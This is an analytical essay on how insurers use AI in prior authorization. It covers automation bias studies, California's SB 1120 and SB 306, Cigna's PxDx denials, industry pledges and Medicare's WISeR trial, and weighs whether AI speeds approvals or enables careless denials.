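Clinicians often fail to correct a faulty tool even when nobody is rushing them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

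The researchers also tested a popular remedy, showing clinicians an explanation of the prediction. The biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over giving the prediction without an explanation. This weakens the hope that a reviewer will notice when a tool treats a group of patients unfairly. Such a bias can be hard to see in a single case, even when it affects thousands.

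Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect the good advice the second group missed rather than harm from the errors.

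These results fit the MedStar experiment on AI-drafted messages, in which most physicians missed each planted error. But none of the three studies tested insurance reviewers. Their participants diagnosed or advised invented patients. An insurer's reviewer instead compares a request with written coverage criteria, which may make some errors easier to spot. The reviewer also works for the company that saves money when a request is denied, and may see the same tool's recommendations thousands of times. Automation bias among insurance reviewers could therefore be weaker or stronger than 11 or 14 points.

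In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. In Green's view, the policies then do harm by legitimizing flawed tools. An agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the institution to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

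The argument applies only partly to SB 1120. Insurers used these tools long before the law, so it did not cause insurers to adopt them, and its penalties fall on the insurer rather than on the doctor who signs. It also regulates the tool itself. But it does not meet Green's central demand, because it does not require insurers to test whether their reviewers catch the software's mistakes, either before or after they start using the software.

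### How strong are the safeguards?

The duty to review the record is SB 1120's strongest safeguard, since a doctor who never opens the file plainly breaks it. An auditor could also check whether doctors comply. Cigna's scorecards show that an insurer can count how many cases each doctor clears, and a computer system can just as easily log whether the doctor opened the record and for how long. The DMHC could look for such evidence in its periodic surveys, and because each failure can carry its own penalty, a plan that denied care in batches could face many penalties. However, the statute doesn't require insurers to log reviews, and a log wouldn't show whether the doctor thought about the record while it was open.

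Even before SB 1120, California required each denial to include the reviewer's name and direct telephone number, but this is a weaker check. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a PxDx denial for a $350 vitamin D test. The medical director who signed it denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, according to Cigna's records. A working telephone number might have made that pace harder to sustain. If just one doctor in a hundred had called, the director would have received 600 calls. But California requires insurers to give the number to the requesting doctor, not the patient, and many doctors have no time to call about a cheap test.

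Van Terheyden's appeal also shows that adding another review does not always improve the decision. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside doctor read the record and found the test justified. The outside reviewer had no stake in the answer, and the same independence makes California's independent medical review the best correction available to a patient whose insurer has made a bad decision.

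Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, where insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. About 12% of those denials were appealed, according to Potter, and insurers or reviewers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials. That is roughly 300,000 reversals, or nearly one in ten denials, while about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged.

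Politicians sometimes treat such overturn rates as error rates. After the PxDx investigation, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna citing a reversal rate of about 80% for certain prior authorization denials. In the letter, which ProPublica reported, she suggested that if that rate was "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial business, policyholders were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. The inference is shaky, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal often brings new information. Still, nearly one reversal for every ten denials means the review process lets through a lot of mistakes or missing paperwork.

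### What SB 1120 leaves out

Several provisions that would make rubber-stamping harder are absent from the law:

- It sets no minimum review time. A fixed minimum would be crude, since some requests are simple and a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else, but it would rule out reviews of a second or two.
- It doesn't ban quotas, bonuses for denials, or targets tied to a tool's predictions. This is the most serious omission, because such incentives act on every case and the insurer controls them.
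- It doesn't require the reviewer to share the requesting doctor's specialty, a rule that legislators dropped from the bill.
- It doesn't require insurers to publish override rates, meaning how often clinicians reject the software's recommendation.
- It doesn't require an insurer to tell a patient that software played a part in that patient's denial.

The last omission has already mattered in court. Three of the six original plaintiffs in the Cigna case lost most of their claims because the company submitted a sworn statement that PxDx had not processed their bills, and they had no evidence to contradict it.

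An override rate near zero could mean that the doctors are rubber-stamping or that the tool is very accurate. Regulators could find out which by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of denials, or by slipping cases with known errors into the queue, as the experimenters did.

Some other states have stricter wording. Arizona's 2025 law, HB 2175, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A doctor who reads the file and then defers to the software may satisfy California's "reviewing and considering" requirement but would have a harder time satisfying Arizona's. Proving that the doctor deferred would be difficult in either state, because there is little evidence of how a doctor reached a judgment, and an insurer could argue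 that a doctor who also looked at the chart did not rely "solely" on the software.

Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision even in part, which could make it risky for an insurer to let software recommend denials at all. In 2025, Maryland instead chose to require insurers to tell the state whether they used AI or other software in their adverse decisions. This constrains individual reviews less, but it gives the regulator a way to find insurers whose denials rise after they adopt such a tool.

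A similar California bill, AB 682 by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, would have made health plans report their denials, including those that involved AI. It did not become law, so the state's regulators must learn about these denials through surveys, complaints and their own requests for data.

California regulators' published instructions on SB 1120 focus on paperwork. The Department of Managed Health Care told health plans to affirm compliance in a filing. The California Department of Insurance issued guidance in May 2025 that mostly restates the statute and explains how federal discrimination rules apply to the software tools. The guidance doesn't specify how long a review should take, whether quotas are acceptable, or how an insurer can prove that a clinician read the record. The insurance department's *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* repeat the ban on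 software denials and refer insurers back to the guidance. None of these documents reports an audit finding or a penalty under SB 1120, or explains how an examiner would detect a clinician signing off on denials without really reviewing them.

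## Does AI speed approvals, as insurers say?

Insurers say that AI gets patients to care sooner. In their account, software compares each request with the coverage criteria, approves it at once if it clearly meets them, and otherwise sends it to a clinician. They say this shortens the wait for most patients and lets clinicians spend their time on the hard cases.

Thornton (2026), policy chief of the national insurers' association AHIP, wrote in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* that plans want the association's current reforms to give patients faster responses, "ideally at the point of care," and doctors less paperwork. *Insurers’ prior authorization commitments, 1 year in*, from Becker's, reports that Kim Keck, who heads the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, promised answers "at the speed of care."

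A survey that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners released in 2025 found that 84% of health insurers used AI, and Monahan notes that most of those insurers used it for utilization review and prior authorization. Insurers have consistently said that they don't use it to deny requests. The 84% figure is weak evidence about speed because it counts insurers, not the requests that software approves without a person.

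The DMHC reads SB 1120 as letting software approve requests without a clinician but not deny them. This makes sense because the insurer is the first to pay for a wrong approval and can correct its own software, whereas a wrong denial falls on a patient, who will probably not appeal. Wrong approvals can also harm patients, since unnecessary surgery carries risks and raises everyone's premiums.

### What insurers pledged in 2025

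In June 2025, federal health officials announced six promises about prior authorization from insurers whose plans cover 257 million Americans. WBHM's *RFK Jr. and Dr. Oz say health insurers will cut red tape* lists real-time approvals for most requests and review of all clinical denials by medical professionals among them. The promise about denials resembles SB 1120, but it is voluntary. Roll Call's *major insurers pledge to improve preauthorization* (2025) notes that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) cannot enforce it.

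The pledge's main target is for insurers to issue at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time in 2027. The target covers only requests that arrive electronically with all the necessary documents. The pledge counts only approvals, although Thornton describes the goal as 80% of all complete electronic requests. When officials announced the pledge, Medicare's director said that more than half of prior authorizations still went through on paper, by phone or by fax. If half of all requests were electronic, and every one of those was complete and deserved approval, meeting the target would give an instant answer to 40% of all requests.

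By mid-2026 the results were mixed. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* says AHIP reported that plans had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, an 11% reduction. The count leaves out prescription drugs, and AHIP did not say which services no longer needed authorization or how the cuts differed between insurers. CMS administrator Mehmet Oz had spoken of public dashboards to track progress, but the government has not produced any.

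Eight insurers that signed the original pledge did not sign an April 2026 update on standard electronic requests. One of them, Medica, said the update posed "a significant technical and operational hurdle." Another, Alignment Health, which sells Medicare Advantage plans in California, objected to sharing confidential member data through a third party. After KFF Health News asked a third, EmblemHealth, why it hadn't signed, the company said it would.

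A separate federal rule requires many insurers to have electronic prior authorization systems running by January 1, 2027. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reported in November that only one in ten is completely ready, according to an industry survey. Most are struggling to connect their computer systems and change how their staff work. Even with good AI, insurers need those connections to approve requests instantly at scale.

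Some employers have made similar promises. *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and others agreed in October to reform prior authorization in their self-funded plans. SB 1120 does not cover those plans, so a voluntary promise matters more to their members.

### How long patients wait

The same federal rule made many insurers publish their 2025 response times and denial rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from 14 large insurers, excluding those for drugs.

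| Market | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Median response, standard | Median response, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 1 day | 0.4 days |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 1 day | 0.8 days |
| Federally run Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 43% | 0.9 days | 1 day |

Insurers are right that the typical answer came quickly, compared with the 14 or 15 days that federal rules then allowed for a standard request. KFF thinks technology, including AI, probably explains part of this speed. But 2025 was the first year of this reporting, so there are no earlier figures for comparison, and insurers did not separate requests handled by software from those handled by people.

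The median also doesn't show how long the slower half of requests take, and insurers don't have to report that. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years. The reported time starts when the doctor submits the request, so it excludes the time a practice spends collecting records.

Insurers that respond quickly can have very different denial rates. In the federal marketplace, UnitedHealth and GuideWell both had median response times under one day, but UnitedHealth denied 21% of standard requests and GuideWell denied 3%. The companies may cover different patients and require approval for different services, so the gap doesn't show that UnitedHealth's reviewers were careless.

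Doctors describe the process much less favorably. In a 2023 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 94% of physicians said prior authorization delayed necessary care, and one in four said it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient, according to *Becker Announces the "Honoring Physician Decisions Act"*, from Senator Josh Becker's office. These percentages count doctors who remember such a case, and a doctor who handles 43 requests a week, the survey's average, has many chances to see one. The results are therefore compatible with a one-day median. The AMA also campaigns against prior authorization.

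Bruce Scott, then president of the AMA, went further and blamed AI. AJMC, a managed-care journal, quotes him as saying that insurers use automated systems for "systematic batch denials with little or no human review." The survey figures on delay and workload can't confirm this, because doctors usually don't see how an insurer reached a denial.

### Medicare's AI trial

In January 2026, CMS began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization, but it now requires approval in those states for 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests with AI, and a human clinician must review every denial. The companies have 72 hours to respond,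 according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

In practice, patients often waited much longer. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, reports that the University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers. Sixteen hospitals in Washington state told their trade association that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old patient who could not leave home because of back pain, got approval for an injection more than seven weeks after the first request, following a denial and an appeal.

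Cantwell opposes the program, and hospitals lose income when Medicare doesn't pay for a procedure. But Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes CMS's own letters to the companies, which support much of the complaint. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The company in Arizona had not sent any decision letters, and Ohio's online portal had missed its extended opening date.

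Doctors also reported errors. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes a radiologist in Oklahoma who documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. Some doctors suspect that the AI makes up facts, but a hurried human could make the same mistake, and the denial doesn't show whether the AI or a person made it. Jeremy Friese, who runs Oklahoma's contractor, Humata Health, had not heard of any such AI errors.

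CMS replied that WISeR "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care," and that the companies were clearing payment backlogs. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the delays "unacceptable" in testimony to Congress, the Miami Herald reported. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review.

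The success rates that companies report can leave out many requests. Friese said Humata's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases in which the clinical data support approval. That figure excludes every request with missing or ambiguous records, which are the most likely to wait. In a presentation with the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, said it was approving about 80% of cases. But it had dismissed about 22% of the 45,000 cases it had logged, for reasons such as an ineligible provider, and was waiting for records on about 15%. If the 80% refers to the remaining cases, roughly half of all cases had ended in approval.

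Approvals were rarer elsewhere. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for the program's records, found that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more requests than it approved.

The companies have a financial reason to deny care, because CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent. CMS's *WISeR payment methodology* lowers their pay when decisions are late or inaccurate, but EFF found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. An insurer also keeps money when it denies care, though it risks losing customers.

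WISeR is a poor test of whether AI is faster than human staff. It started in a rush and added an approval step where most patients had none, so almost any wait was new. It does show that decisions can still be slow with quick software if records go missing, portals don't open or nobody sends the letter.

### Fast approvals and careless denials

A hypothetical example shows how the insurers and their critics could both be right. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests, and its software approves 80,000 immediately and sends the other 20,000 to clinicians. If each review takes five minutes, the clinicians need about 1,667 hours, or roughly ten months of full-time work for one person. If each takes 1.2 seconds, the average reported at Cigna, they need less than seven hours.

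The example also shows the appeal of automation. Reviewing all 100,000 requests by hand at five minutes each would take about 8,333 hours. If software cleared the easy cases, the insurer could keep the same staff and give clinicians 25 minutes for each hard one, or it could cut the staff.

Suppose that half of the 20,000 requests deserve approval. Careful reviewers approve 10,000 and deny 10,000. Reviewers who sign a denial every 1.2 seconds deny all 20,000, half of them wrongly. Either way, 80% of patients get instant approval and the median response time is close to zero. The overall approval rate drops from 90% to 80%, but an outsider could easily attribute that to sicker patients or stricter criteria. Someone would have to reread the files to find the 10,000 wrong denials.

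Sorting the requests can also bias the clinician who reviews them. If software approves every clear case, the clinician knows that it did not approve any of the files in the queue. A file's presence there works as a recommendation to deny, even if the screen shows none. In the example, only 10% of all requests deserve denial, but half of those in the queue do. A reviewer who denies half the cases may come to expect a denial before opening the file, and automation bias would make that worse.

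An insurer could weaken this signal by mixing in copies of requests the software had already approved, without telling reviewers which ones they were. No patient would wait longer, because the patients whose requests were copied would already have their approvals.

### Requiring fewer authorizations

An insurer that approves nearly every request for a service could stop requiring requests. Senator Josh Becker's SB 306 of 2025, which Newsom signed, takes this approach. According to *Governor Signs Legislation to Streamline Critical Healthcare Access*, from Becker's office, the DMHC will list services that plans approve at least 90% of the time and exempt them from prior authorization. The law excludes experimental treatments and cases of fraud. The exemptions cannot take effect immediately because the department needs approval data to draw up the list.

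For the services it lists, SB 306 is better for patients than fast software because nobody has to prepare a request, and neither a program nor a hurried doctor can wrongly deny one.

AHIP's general defense of prior authorization is an argument against going far in this direction. Thornton wrote that up to 25% of American health care is wasteful or harmful, and that premiums would rise 5% a year without prior authorization. Exempting only the services that insurers almost always approve should raise premiums much less than abolishing prior authorization altogether.

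A better argument for insurers is that a doctor who expects paperwork or a refusal may not order a doubtful procedure in the first place, which the approval rate doesn't count. WISeR provides some evidence of this. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six trial states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, which suggests that the new requirement caused the drop.

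Some of that drop came from denials and delays, so it overstates how much doctors chose to hold back. The effect also faded in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the procedures that were not performed would have been wasteful. Still, use of a service could rise once SB 306 exempts it, and California should measure whether it does.

Other programs grant exemptions by service or by provider. Massachusetts collected detailed data from insurers, then banned prior authorization for a range of in-network services, including physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) describes a one-year WISeR exemption for individual providers with an average approval rate of at least 80%. This keeps a check on doctors whose requests are often denied, but their patients still wait, even when they need the care.

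SB 306 and automatic approval mostly help with the same easy cases. In the invented example, a 90% threshold might eliminate the need for many of the 80,000 requests that software already approves, and most of the 20,000 would still go to a clinician. Mike Gartner, who runs an organization that helps patients overturn denials, told KFF Health News that insurers still disproportionately deny the costliest care, such as cancer treatment. Such care is less likely to reach the 90% threshold.
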